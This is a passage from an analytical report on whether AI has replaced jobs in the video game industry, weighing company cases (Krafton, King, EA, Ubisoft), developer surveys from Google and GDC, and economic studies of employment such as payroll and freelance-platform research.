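The size of the payments suggests that managers did not expect to fill many of the empty posts soon. An employee who leaves with 36 months' salary costs Krafton as much as three more years of employment, so the company saves nothing until the fourth year, and then only if it hires no replacement. Alternatively, Krafton may have been willing to pay that much to replace one set of skills with another.

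Krafton had just announced a record profit, so it doesn't fit well with Buser's picture of an industry cutting jobs because its business is broken. But nobody outside the company knew how many departures it wanted, according to WN Hub's *KRAFTON has offered some employees the option to resign*. Bae's remarks and the company's statement are strong evidence of what managers were thinking, but they don't identify any task that AI had taken over, so the case is weak evidence of what the software could do.

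### King: staff who say their own tools replaced them

Staff at King, the Microsoft-owned maker of Candy Crush, made the most direct accusation. In July 2025 the company was preparing to cut about 200 jobs. Several employees anonymously told Mobilegamer.biz, for its article *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*, that many of those leaving had spent years building and training AI tools to do their work.

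"Most of level design has been wiped," one of them said, and "those AI tools are basically replacing the teams". The same person said King was also removing its copywriters because it had AI tools that the copywriters had helped create. The cuts affected user researchers, testers, middle managers and about half of the London team behind Farm Heroes Saga, roughly 50 people.

Software could plausibly take over level design at King. A Candy Crush level is a small grid with a goal and a limited number of moves, which makes it far simpler to design than a town in Monster Hunter. The game has thousands of levels. A program can produce many versions of a level, play each one repeatedly and discard those that are too hard or too easy.

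King's head of AI, Asadi, had earlier described the tools as "a co-pilot for designing" in an interview quoted by GameFromScratch's *Candy Crush Developer King Announce Layoffs* (2025). She expected them to improve as designers used them, and thought designers might one day create levels from written prompts. A tool that learns from its users can reduce the need for them over time, even if nobody built it for that purpose.

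Managers instead told staff that King had too many layers and processes slowing down development, and that people had become too specialised. "The industry is changing fast, and our business has not been growing," they wrote in an internal memo quoted by Gaming Amigos' *King Confirms 200 Job Cuts* (2025). Neither King nor Microsoft had answered Mobilegamer.biz's request for comment when it published the story. Microsoft was cutting more than 9,000 jobs across the company that month, so some cuts at King would have been likely anyway.

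The staff knew what the tools could do, but they may not have known why their managers chose particular jobs. Their account includes other motives, such as getting rid of people who had complained. AI design tools also can't explain why King removed middle managers. The number of jobs lost to AI was therefore probably well below 200, but Gaming Amigos wrote that AI would replace all 200 and cited the memo as proof. In the passage it quotes, managers wrote about growth and layers of management.

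King could settle much of this by publishing a few numbers. If it kept releasing as many levels with far fewer designers, and didn't send the work to contractors, the tools almost certainly replaced people. If it soon advertised for level designers again, either the staff or King's managers were probably wrong about the tools.

Buser has named King as a Google Cloud customer, though there is no sign that King's design tools came from Google. King staff had accused the company in the press of replacing teams with AI a year before Buser made his claim about team size to Gizmodo.

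### Electronic Arts: savings the buyers hoped for

In September 2025 a group led by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund agreed to buy Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of Battlefield and The Sims, for $55 billion. The deal would leave EA with about $20 billion of debt. People involved told the Financial Times that the investors were counting on AI to cut costs and raise profits, according to GamesRadar+'s *EA's new buyers reportedly hope AI can be used*. The article added that it was unclear what the AI would do.

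A summary of the Financial Times' *Electronic Arts buyout shows how the private equity game has changed* (2025) was more specific and suggested that AI "could replace software engineers" and reduce the $2 billion a year that EA spends on research and development. That wording is the newspaper's, so it doesn't prove that the buyers planned to dismiss engineers, but it does show that people close to the deal were discussing AI as a way to lower the cost of running a game company, and that wages were the most obvious saving.

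The sale of EA closed on 4 August 2026, less than three weeks before Buser's talk. EA promised its lenders $700 million in annual savings, including $170 million in "organizational efficiencies". *Fans Fear EA Bloodbath Amid $700 Million In Reported Cost Cutting* (Gach, 2026) calls that phrase code for layoffs. If an average employee costs $150,000 a year, $170 million is about 1,100 jobs. Gach also reports that EA has been moving support work, such as customer service, to cheaper overseas firms and increasingly to AI, but gives no job numbers.

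EA's debt is enough to explain the pressure to cut jobs, even without AI. Its bonds pay between 6.25% and 8.75%, according to Outlook Respawn's *EA is Private Now. The Staff Cutting Started Months Ago* (2026). At those rates, $20 billion of debt costs $1.25–1.75 billion a year in interest. tbreak's *EA Promised Its New Saudi Owners $700M in Cuts* puts the company's annual earnings at about $1.5 billion, so interest could use up all of its earnings. EA cut staff in February, March and June, before the buyout closed.

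The largest cuts since then don't look like automation. Mobilegamer.biz's *400 jobs cut at EA* (2026) reports that EA cut about 400 jobs, or 3% of its workforce, in October. EA closed BioWare, the studio behind Mass Effect and Dragon Age, and stopped work on a new Sims game while investing in other games, probably including a Star Wars shooter. It dropped projects along with the people making them, whereas a company replacing engineers with AI would be more likely to keep its projects and staff them with fewer people.

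AI may matter more at EA in the next few years. The owners need savings and have reportedly counted on AI to provide some, so they have a strong reason to try it on programming and testing. EA is now private and publishes less about its finances, so any such change will be harder to see.

### Ubisoft, and the cuts that merely coincided with AI

In November 2026 the French publisher Ubisoft announced a generative AI subsidiary, Motherbrain, and confirmed that it had lost 5,200 employees in four years. Shanklin (2026) mentions both the AI venture and the latest layoffs in one headline, *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*. Kerr (2026), in *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, leaves readers to decide whether the subsidiary and the lost jobs are related.

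Motherbrain can't have caused the four years of departures that came before it. Ubisoft had been cancelling games, closing studios and leaving posts empty since 2022 because of delays and weak sales. The departures may instead be part of the reason for Motherbrain, since Kerr writes that one of the subsidiary's purposes is to support Ubisoft's shrinking workforce. A company that has already lost people may use AI to cover some of their work, which would give it less reason to rehire when business improves.

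Journalists often mention AI and layoffs together without evidence of a link. 80 Level's *Square Enix Announces Plans to Automate QA With AI* (2025) lists Square Enix among companies where layoffs and enthusiasm for AI "seem to be going hand in hand". Square Enix cut overseas jobs on the same day it published its target for automating QA. Most large publishers now use AI and most have cut jobs, so the two would often coincide even if they were unrelated.

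Microsoft may have cut back its games business partly to pay for its enormous spending on AI computing. But a company's public accounts rarely show whether savings in one division paid for computers in another.

### Which of Buser's claims the cases contradict

The table lists the four cases from the strongest link with AI to the weakest.

| Case | Link with AI | Intent | Team size | Employment |
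|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafton, 2025 | The company tied a hiring freeze to its AI strategy | Not contradicted, since the stated aim was productivity | Probably contradicted, but no figures for any team | Fewer openings at one company |
| King, 2025 | Staff said AI tools were replacing them | Not contradicted by what managers told staff | Contradicted if the staff are right | Some of about 200 jobs lost |
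| EA, 2025–26 | People close to the buyout expected AI savings | Comes close, but names no team | No evidence yet | Some support work moving to AI, amount unknown |
| Ubisoft, 2026 | An AI subsidiary appeared alongside layoffs | Not contradicted | Teams shrank, but mostly before the subsidiary existed | Losses with other likely causes |

None of the four companies announced that it was adopting AI to remove a particular team, so Buser's remark about intent still holds, partly because it is so narrow. Managers at King, for example, could have sincerely built a tool to help designers and decided two years later that they needed fewer designers.

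Buser's claim about team size is harder to defend, mainly because of accounts from King. Several people inside the company described particular teams that shrank and the tools that took over their work. They spoke anonymously and may be bitter, but their accounts are more specific than Buser's recollection that he had seen no such case.

These cases are weak evidence about total employment. All the jobs lost at King amount to about 2% of Satvat's total for 2025. That total leaves out Krafton's freeze, which might have affected more people in the end.

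### Why companies give AI the credit, or keep quiet about it

A company can have good reason to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because saying that AI has raised productivity sounds better, especially to investors, than admitting it hired too many people. Companies outside games have become more willing to name AI as a reason for cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) cites the airline Lufthansa, which gave AI as one of its reasons for eliminating 4,000 administrative jobs by 2030. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, and described the move as a bet on AI changing productivity. Because that is a bet on the future, AI may not yet have done the work of anyone who left.

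Game companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Many players object to AI in games and may refuse to buy games that use it, whereas few passengers care whether an airline's back office uses AI. EA has tried to satisfy both investors and players. Gach reports that it has told investors AI could transform its business while promising to keep low-quality generated material out of finished games. A publisher that admitted replacing its writers with AI would also risk angering the artists and programmers it still needs.

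Suppose AI really eliminates *T* jobs, companies conceal a share *h* of them, and people wrongly blame AI for another *F*. The number of jobs publicly attributed to AI is then

*T* × (1 − *h*) + *F*

If 200 job cuts were publicly attributed to AI, the true number could be zero, if every attribution was mistaken, or 1,000, if companies hid 80% of the cuts AI caused. Counting announcements can't distinguish between these cases, so the fact that few game companies openly blame AI only weakly supports Buser's denial.

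A company's hiring and output after a job cut are better evidence of AI's role than its announcement. If the company attributes the cut to AI but hires people or contractors for the same tasks within a year, it probably had another reason. AI becomes a likely explanation, even if the company denies that it played any part, when a smaller team keeps up the same output without extra outsourcing.

### What unions have won and asked for

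Unions can't usually stop a company from adopting AI, but they can make it negotiate. At King, managers had to consult unions before finalising the cuts, and told staff to expect a new organisation chart in September. The talks gave employees some say over who left, but also kept many people waiting all summer to learn whether they still had a job.

Testers at ZeniMax, a group of Microsoft-owned studios, are represented by a union that is part of the Communications Workers of America. The union reached an agreement on AI with Microsoft in December 2023, and about 300 testers approved a full contract in 2025. The company can still automate testing, but it has to notify the union when AI might affect members' work and negotiate over the effects if the union asks.

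Voice and motion-capture actors in SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike against major game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Under the contract they then approved, a studio must get a performer's consent to make a digital replica of them and disclose how it will use the replica. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use their replicas to produce new lines.

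The actors' rules make it harder for a studio to replace someone it has already recorded, but they don't require it to hire an actor for the next game. The testers' rules, by contrast, cover any AI that changes the job, regardless of whose work trained it. Under them, the union would also learn about automation that a company didn't want to announce, which is the information most conspicuously missing at King and Krafton.

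## What surveys of game developers show

Surveys of workers can show how they use AI and whether they have lost their jobs, which employers don't always announce. Two large surveys asked people in games about both, and their figures for AI use were very different. In a summer 2025 survey for Google Cloud, 90% of game developers said they used AI. A few months later, a Game Developers Conference (GDC) survey put the figure at 36%. Buser says the gap comes from developers who won't admit to using it.

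### Who answered

The Harris Poll, a polling company, ran Google's survey online between 20 June and 9 July 2025. It questioned 615 adults working in game development in the United States, South Korea, Finland, Norway and Sweden, according to Google Cloud's *90% of Games Developers Already Using AI in Workflows* (2025). Buser later told Mobilegamer.biz that Google had surveyed "studios all over the world", but Harris surveyed individuals, none of them in Japan, China, Canada or the UK.

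In Google Cloud's survey *How developers are using generative AI*, 95% of respondents said that AI reduced repetitive tasks and 94% expected it to lower development costs in the long term. On jobs, 62% said new AI-focused roles had emerged and 56% said existing roles now included AI tasks. Google gave no figure for roles that had disappeared, so the survey can't show whether AI displaced workers. Google did predict that studios would need more AI specialists and would see "a shift away from manual asset creation or scripting in certain areas", work that artists and designers do now.

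GDC has surveyed the industry for more than a decade. It published two editions in 2026 because it moved the report from the start of the year to the end (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). The table compares both editions with Google's survey. The January figures come from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), and most of the November figures come from GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*.

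| | Harris for Google, mid-2025 | GDC, January 2026 | GDC, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 615 | Over 2,300 | Over 2,600 |
| Location | Five countries | 54% in the US | 69 countries, 63% in the US |
| Employer | 86% at companies with 500 or more staff | At most 30% at companies with 250 or more | – |
| What counts as use | "Some form of AI" in development work | Generative AI tools as part of the job | Generative AI tools at work |
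| Share using it | 90% | 36% | 40% |

### What the margin of error covers

Google gives a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of 615 people, at 95% confidence, gives almost the same number:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 615) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an evenly split answer, where chance has the largest effect. For an answer of 90%, the margin is about 2.4 points. GDC gives a margin of 3 points for its January survey. Chance therefore can't explain a gap of 54 points.

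The margin-of-error formula assumes that every game developer had the same chance of taking part. It would give 4 points for any 615 people, even if Harris had found them all in the queue for a talk on AI. Harris didn't weight the answers to match the workforce, and Google's notes describe them as "only representative of the individuals who completed the survey". The notes also list errors that the margin leaves out, such as those caused by missing groups, people who don't reply and the wording of questions.

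GDC's sample isn't random either. More than half of its January respondents had attended the conference, and GDC acknowledges that North America and Western Europe are overrepresented. Only about 3% of respondents, or roughly 70 people, worked in quality assurance or player support. Even in a random sample, a group that small would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the survey is a poor guide to testers, whose work Capcom and Square Enix are automating.

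### Are developers hiding their use of AI?

The 40–50% that Buser attributes to other surveys is closest to the 52% of GDC respondents who said in January that their company or department used generative AI. The 36% who said they used it themselves are the fairer comparison.

Suppose a share *u* of developers really use AI and a share *d* of those users deny it. The share who report using it is then

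*u* × (1 − *d*)

If 90% of developers use AI, 60% of those users would have to deny it for GDC's survey to find 36%. About 84% of the people who answered "no" would then be lying.

Some developers hide their use of AI. "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash," a game designer in California wrote to GDC. But the designer told GDC, which suggests that people who keep quiet around colleagues may still be honest in a survey that doesn't name them.

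People whose employers ban generative AI have another reason to lie about using it. In January, 16% of respondents said their employer had such a ban. Even if all of them secretly used it and had denied it, the share of respondents using it would rise only to 52%.

GDC also asked about AI use at respondents' companies, and 35% said their company or department didn't use it, while another 13% were unsure. This question is a further test of whether nine in ten developers use AI, because people who hide their own use have less reason to deny that anyone else uses it. If nine in ten did, few people would work in a company where nobody did. Some respondents could be unaware of AI use that their colleagues hide, but that probably doesn't explain the answers of a third of the sample.

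Carcasole, in *“Roughly Nine Out of Ten” Game Devs Are Already Using AI*, also doubts Buser's explanation and notes that anyone can examine GDC's report, though the same is true of Google's. The 52% is a share of respondents, dozens of whom may work at the same large studio, so it doesn't show that a majority of studios use generative AI, as Carcasole takes it to.

Buser's explanation also assumes that developers were more honest with Google's pollster than with GDC. They might have been, but people can also exaggerate their use of AI, since someone whose employer is promoting it may not want to seem behind.

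A list experiment could measure how many people lie. The pollster randomly splits respondents into two groups and gives one a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other group gets the same list plus "I used generative AI at work last month". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so nobody has to admit to a specific one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of the second group used AI. The method needs a large sample, but GDC's sample would probably be big enough for a rough estimate.

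### Other explanations for the gap

The survey results probably depend heavily on what counts as AI. GamesBeat's *90% of games devs are using AI in workflows* (2025) says the 90% use "some form of AI". Game developers have called the software that controls NPCs "AI" for decades, so a programmer who writes the code that makes a guard chase the player could truthfully report using AI in Google's survey but not in GDC's. The same confusion may explain why 87% of Google's respondents said they used AI agents in mid-2025. The uses they reported included NPC behaviour and adjusting a game's difficulty, which studios automated long before generative AI.

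A survey that lists many possible uses can also produce a high total, because the total counts anyone who ticks at least one. In Google's survey, 36% of respondents used AI for level design, animation and dialogue writing. If 36% of people ticked each of five unrelated uses, about 89% would tick at least one (1 − 0.64⁵). The actual total would be lower, because people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for another. Google published its results without the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the 90% came from a single question or a list like this.

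Employment status could also explain some of the gap. Harris surveyed only people working in game development, whereas 21% of GDC's November respondents were unemployed, according to Yam News's *遊戲開發者大會報告* (2026). If all the unemployed respondents said they didn't use AI at work, the share who said they did would be about 51% among people with jobs, compared with 40% among all respondents.

Use of generative AI also varies by type of employer. Yam News reports that 70% of GDC's respondents at mobile-only studios used it, as did 58% of those on free-to-play teams. Google's sample came mostly from large companies, which might be further ahead in adopting AI than the small studios in GDC's sample. But 86% of Google's respondents worked mainly on game engines, which should have lowered Google's figure, since only 30% of people at game studios in GDC's January survey used generative AI, compared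 with 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms.

Country seems to matter less, at least in GDC's sample. AI use was 44% outside the United States in November, which implies about 38% inside it. If the sample had included only respondents outside the United States, the total would have been only 4 points higher. South Korea could still be well above the average. GDC's Beth Elderkin told Takahashi that views in Asia differ from those in North America and Europe.

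Google's survey came first and AI use has grown since, which makes the gap harder to explain. Differences in definitions, employers and employment status probably explain more of it than dishonesty does. No group mentioned here reached 90% in GDC's surveys, so Google's figure is a poor estimate of how many game developers use generative AI.

### More use, and much more dislike

GDC's surveys show that game developers' use of AI has grown slowly, while their opinions of it have changed sharply. The 2025 usage figure comes from Hult (2025) in Fortune.

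| GDC edition | Use generative AI | Positive effect on industry | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | About a third | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| January 2026 | 36% | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| November 2026 | 40% | 8% | 35% | 55% |

GDC changed its questions and widened its sample for the January edition, and warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years. These changes may have exaggerated the jump from 30% to 52%, but opinion was already getting worse.

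The people who make the games disliked AI most. In January, 64% of artists, 63% of designers and writers, and 59% of programmers thought AI's effect was negative. Executives were more favourable, with 19% calling it positive, and senior managers were more likely than junior staff to use AI. This could be because managers see the benefits across a whole project or have less reason to fear for their own jobs.

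Developers can dislike AI for reasons other than fear of losing work. GDC's respondents also objected to the energy it uses and to companies training it on other people's work. An artist in Ukraine called AI theft and added, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." In January, 6% of respondents said their employer made it compulsory. Rising use therefore doesn't show that developers have come to accept AI, as Buser expects players to.

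How people use AI matters more for jobs than how many use it. Among AI users in the January survey, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, but only 22% for testing or debugging and 19% for generating assets such as images. Those who used it for testing or debugging were therefore about 8% of the whole sample. In Google's survey, 47% said AI was speeding up playtesting and balancing, though they may have been describing their studio's work rather than their own.

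### Layoffs, and the reasons companies gave

In January, 28% of GDC's respondents had lost a job in a layoff within the previous two years. By November it was 34%, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*, and more than half of those laid off still had no new job. The November sample had a larger share of respondents from the United States, where layoffs were more common, but with January's mix of countries, November's figure would still have been about 33%.

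GDC came closest to asking directly about AI in January, when it asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their company had given. They could choose up to three:

- restructuring, 43%
- budget cuts, 38%
- market conditions, 38%
- a cancelled project, 32%
- a change of strategy, 31%
- automation or AI, 6%

The 6% counts somewhat against Buser's remark about intent, because some companies evidently did cite automation or AI when they cut jobs, though cutting jobs may not have been their aim in adopting it. The figure represents only about 25 to 70 people, depending on whether GDC asked everyone whose company had layoffs or only those who lost their own job, and some of them may have worked for the same company.

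The 6% can't reliably be used to estimate how many of the 9,197 layoffs Satvat counted in 2025 were due to AI. A company that gave three reasons may have cut most of the jobs because of the other two, and others may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

GDC also asked respondents what they thought caused the layoffs and analysed more than 1,200 written answers. Many blamed mismanagement, greed and unrealistic expectations, and some blamed AI. GDC didn't report how many.

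The people who use AI most don't seem to be the ones losing their jobs. In the January survey, business staff were among the heaviest users, but only 8% of those in business operations and services had lost a job in a layoff in the past year, compared with 20% of game designers. In the November survey, Americans used AI less than respondents elsewhere but were more likely to have gone through a layoff (39% against 26%). This is weak evidence against a link between AI and layoffs, because labour laws differ between countries and the person who uses a tool may not be the person it displaces. For example, a marketing manager who generates an image might otherwise have paid an illustrator.

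Neither Google nor GDC, in its January report, says how many artists, writers, testers, translators or voice actors have lost work to AI. GDC also surveyed small groups of students and educators. Three-quarters of about 50 students were worried about their job prospects, and 87% of 105 educators expected or had already seen harm to their students' chances of finding work in games. The students cited AI, but also a shortage of entry-level jobs and competition from experienced workers who had lost their jobs.

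### What written answers and interviews add

Written answers can show how AI affects work in ways that percentages don't. A business director in Washington state told GDC they had "already lost a job" and knew "countless others" who had lost theirs to AI. A solo developer in Germany considered AI fair for anything too big for one person and a few freelancers, because the alternative was not making the game. In that case AI might create work, though it could also take some from the freelancers. A machine-learning employee in New Mexico described a platform intended to "put all game devs out of work" by letting children create games with prompts. This is the aim of a company making a tool rather than a studio adopting one, but it shows that some people in the industry intend to replace developers.

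*Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 developers, whose credits range from Dispatch and Marvel Rivals to Uncharted and Dragon Age. Unlike a survey form, an interview allows for follow-up questions, so an interviewer can ask someone like the director in Washington state which tasks the software took over, whether it did them well and who checks its work now. But so few interviews can't show how common an experience is, especially in an article about developers who don't want to use AI.

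Unions also hear about individual cases, but they campaign on the issue. In *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, the British union IWGB Game Workers and worker groups from Ireland, Spain and Italy write that generative AI is already harming game workers. Their definition covers work that players never see, such as concept art and first-draft translations, which is useful because freelancers often do those jobs. But the document is a manifesto rather than a survey, so it can't show how many people have lost work.

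### What workers can't know about a lost job

An honest survey respondent, like the staff at King, may know what the software can do but not why a job disappeared. An illustrator whose commissions stop can't tell whether the client switched to an image generator, found someone cheaper or cancelled the game. Someone who never gets an interview knows even less, and may have applied for a job the studio decided not to fill.

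Surveys can also miss the people most affected. Harris excluded anyone who had lost their job and not found another in game development. GDC's survey includes unemployed people but is less likely to reach those who have left for another industry. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, which would push the results the other way.

GDC could get more reliable answers by asking developers about tasks instead of studios' motives. A writer may not know why a studio cut her colleague's job, but she probably knows whether another employee, a contractor or an AI model now writes his item descriptions. If GDC asked the same people every year, it could also see whether they stayed in games and how their work changed.

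## What employment statistics and causal studies show

An illustrator whose commissions stop can't tell whether AI is the reason. But if work declines mainly for people whose tasks AI can do, AI becomes a likely cause. Economists have looked for this pattern in payroll and tax records covering whole countries. Very little of their research is about games, so its relevance here depends largely on how well the findings apply to game development.

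### Counts of games jobs

The available counts don't show a collapse in games employment. The United Kingdom had about twice as many games jobs in 2024 as in 2014, and Satvat estimates that the global workforce grew slightly over four years even as North America's shrank. But the British comparison covers only those two years, so it can't show whether growth stopped when generative AI arrived.

Canada's monthly figures are better for that purpose, although they don't show games separately. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026), at Statistics Canada and Canadian Heritage, set employment in each industry at 100 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Canada classifies video game publishers under software publishing, and firms that provide game design and development services under computer systems design. Both categories also include many companies unrelated to games.

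| Month | Software publishers | Computer systems design | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 71.6 | 61.8 | 93.7 |
| July 2022 | 102.5 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| November 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 94.1 | 101.9 | 101.2 |
| November 2024 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 100.7 |
| November 2025 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 100.6 |

Employment at software publishers grew by 40% in the five years before ChatGPT and then fell by 9% in three years. Most of the decline came too early for AI to be a likely cause. Employment peaked in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and about two-thirds of the fall after November 2022 had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot in seven months. AI is a more plausible cause of the smaller decline since then.

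Mehdi and colleagues list other influences in Canada: rapid immigration, a sharp drop in job vacancies from mid-2022 and trade tensions with the United States from early 2025. A trend combines all these influences, so the trend alone is not enough to separate their effects.

Job adverts can change sooner than headcounts, and adverts sorted by discipline might show whether studios stopped looking for concept artists before they stopped looking for programmers. But generative AI makes adverts easy to write, so employers may post more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill.

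### How exposed game jobs are

Researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or speed up its tasks. Mehdi and colleagues also score complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to help the person doing the job. They call a score high if it is above the median for all occupations.

In Canadian game companies, 79% of the jobs held by men and 72% of those held by women had high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, the combination in which AI has the most potential to replace tasks. In other industries, the shares were 22% for men and 45% for women. About 3% of game jobs had low exposure.

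These scores describe what AI might do, based on employees' occupations in 2021, before ChatGPT. They can't show whether replacing anyone would be worthwhile or legal for an employer. Surveys of employers suggest that few had replaced workers with AI by mid-2025. In Canada's information and cultural industries, 36% of businesses reported using AI, and around 6% of those said it had led them to reduce employment. That is about 2% of all businesses in the sector, though the figure presumably excludes jobs that companies never created because of AI.

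### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

The usual causal study measures how much employment changed after a certain date, often November 2022, in jobs with high and low exposure to AI, then subtracts one group's change from the other's. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

Suppose a country has 1,000 game developers and 1,000 kitchen workers in November 2022, and both groups have been growing at the same rate. Three years later it has 900 developers and 1,050 kitchen workers. If the groups would otherwise have moved together, there should be 1,050 developers as well, so the estimated effect of AI is

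(900 − 1,000) − (1,050 − 1,000) = −150 jobs

Now suppose that publishers were going to cancel games anyway, because borrowing had become expensive and they had hired too many people during the pandemic, and that without AI the country would have had only 880 developers. In that case AI saved 20 jobs, perhaps by keeping a few small studios in business, but the study's estimate is that it eliminated 150.

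A comparison between game developers and cooks would count most of the games downturn as an effect of AI, because the downturn began within months of ChatGPT's release and hit game developers much harder. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but that wouldn't reveal the problem here, because in the example they did.

Comparing workers within the same studio controls for anything that affects the whole studio equally. But so few game jobs have low exposure to AI that a researcher would have to compare highly exposed jobs with slightly less exposed ones. A downturn also affects disciplines at different times. If a publisher stops approving new games, concept artists run out of work first, while testers stay busy on games that are nearly finished. In employment figures, that pattern would look very much like the effect of image generators.

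*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compares French firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, using data from before generative AI spread. Employment and sales both rose after adoption, but the effect varied by use. Employment grew when firms used AI for computer security and fell when they used it for administrative processes.

Of the economic studies, this one best fits Buser's account of AI being added to an existing team. But companies choose when to adopt AI, and a firm that expects to grow may be more willing to invest in it. Before Capcom built its testing agents, it was already hiring more than 100 developers a year. If an adopter grows by taking customers from its rivals, the comparison also makes AI look better for jobs than it is, because the rivals' losses widen the gap between them and the adopter.

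### Freelance illustration, writing and coding

Studios can drop freelancers much faster than they can cut permanent staff, so freelance markets are a sensible place to look for early effects of AI. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job posts on a large online freelancing platform. After ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could easily automate, mainly writing and coding, fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depended more on manual skills. Posts for image creation, including graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17% after image generators became available.

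These findings are the closest of the economy-wide results to the work that game studios buy from outsiders. A small studio might well use such a platform to hire someone to draw item icons or write descriptions. The speed of the change also makes AI a more convincing explanation here than for layoffs at big publishers, because a client can replace a £50 commission with an image generator the same afternoon.

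The study's data end in 2023, however, when the tools were much weaker than they are now, so the effect on simple commissions may have grown. Clients might also have come back after being disappointed by the results. The platform handled mostly small jobs for all kinds of business. A large publisher that commissions hundreds of 3D models under a long contract, with its own technical standards, can't switch to AI so easily.

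A fall in posts also doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in income. Some clients may have stopped advertising their lowest-paid jobs but kept advertising the rest. Others may have combined several commissions into one, or paid an illustrator to correct the software's output.

### The 19% gap among young American workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed economy-wide study. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and follows employment in each from November 2022 to June 2026.

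Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment, which does not mean it fell by 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

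Older workers in the same occupations did well, which is the best reason to take the finding seriously. A slump in exposed industries would probably have hurt 40-year-olds too. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't only an after-effect of the software hiring boom.

Their results are less certain when they adjust for education. The next table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth. It covers only firms with records going back to 2018, and each row adjusts for different characteristics of the occupations.

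| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education roughly halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, chance could explain what is left. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what people learn from books and courses, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave both possibilities open and call their findings descriptive, not causal. They also found that a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs had opened before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but had closed again by late 2022.

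In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler argue that the jobs most exposed to AI can mostly be done from home, and that employers may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the effect of AI largely disappears once they separate it from the effect of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15 points. Neither result refutes the other, because Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of new hires, while the Stanford group looks at how many young people are employed. Remote work is relevant to games because many studios went remote in 2020 and some still are.

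The 19% can't be applied directly to game development. The payroll sample includes only full-time employees, so it misses freelancers. It follows only firms that were present from January 2021 to June 2026, which excludes studios that opened or closed in that time, and it contains few firms with fewer than ten people. An artist at a game studio gets the same exposure score as an artist at an advertising agency. The interest-rate adjustment also works by occupation, so it can't account for the collapse of investment in games.

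One of the study's results may apply more directly to games. It used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell only in the occupations where AI mostly does the task. In GDC's January survey, far more developers used AI for research and brainstorming than for testing or making assets. If the American pattern holds for games, the common uses of AI are less of a threat to jobs, and beginners in testing are at more risk than most.

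### France, Canada and Sweden

The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring but not in headcount. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer contracts also ended. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

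That last result gives some support to Buser's claim about team size, though a company's total can stay the same while one team shrinks and another grows. "Not significantly different" could also mean that the effect was too small for the data to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect, partly because companies' adoption is still modest. Game developers work with digital text, images and code, so an average across French companies could understate the effect at studios.

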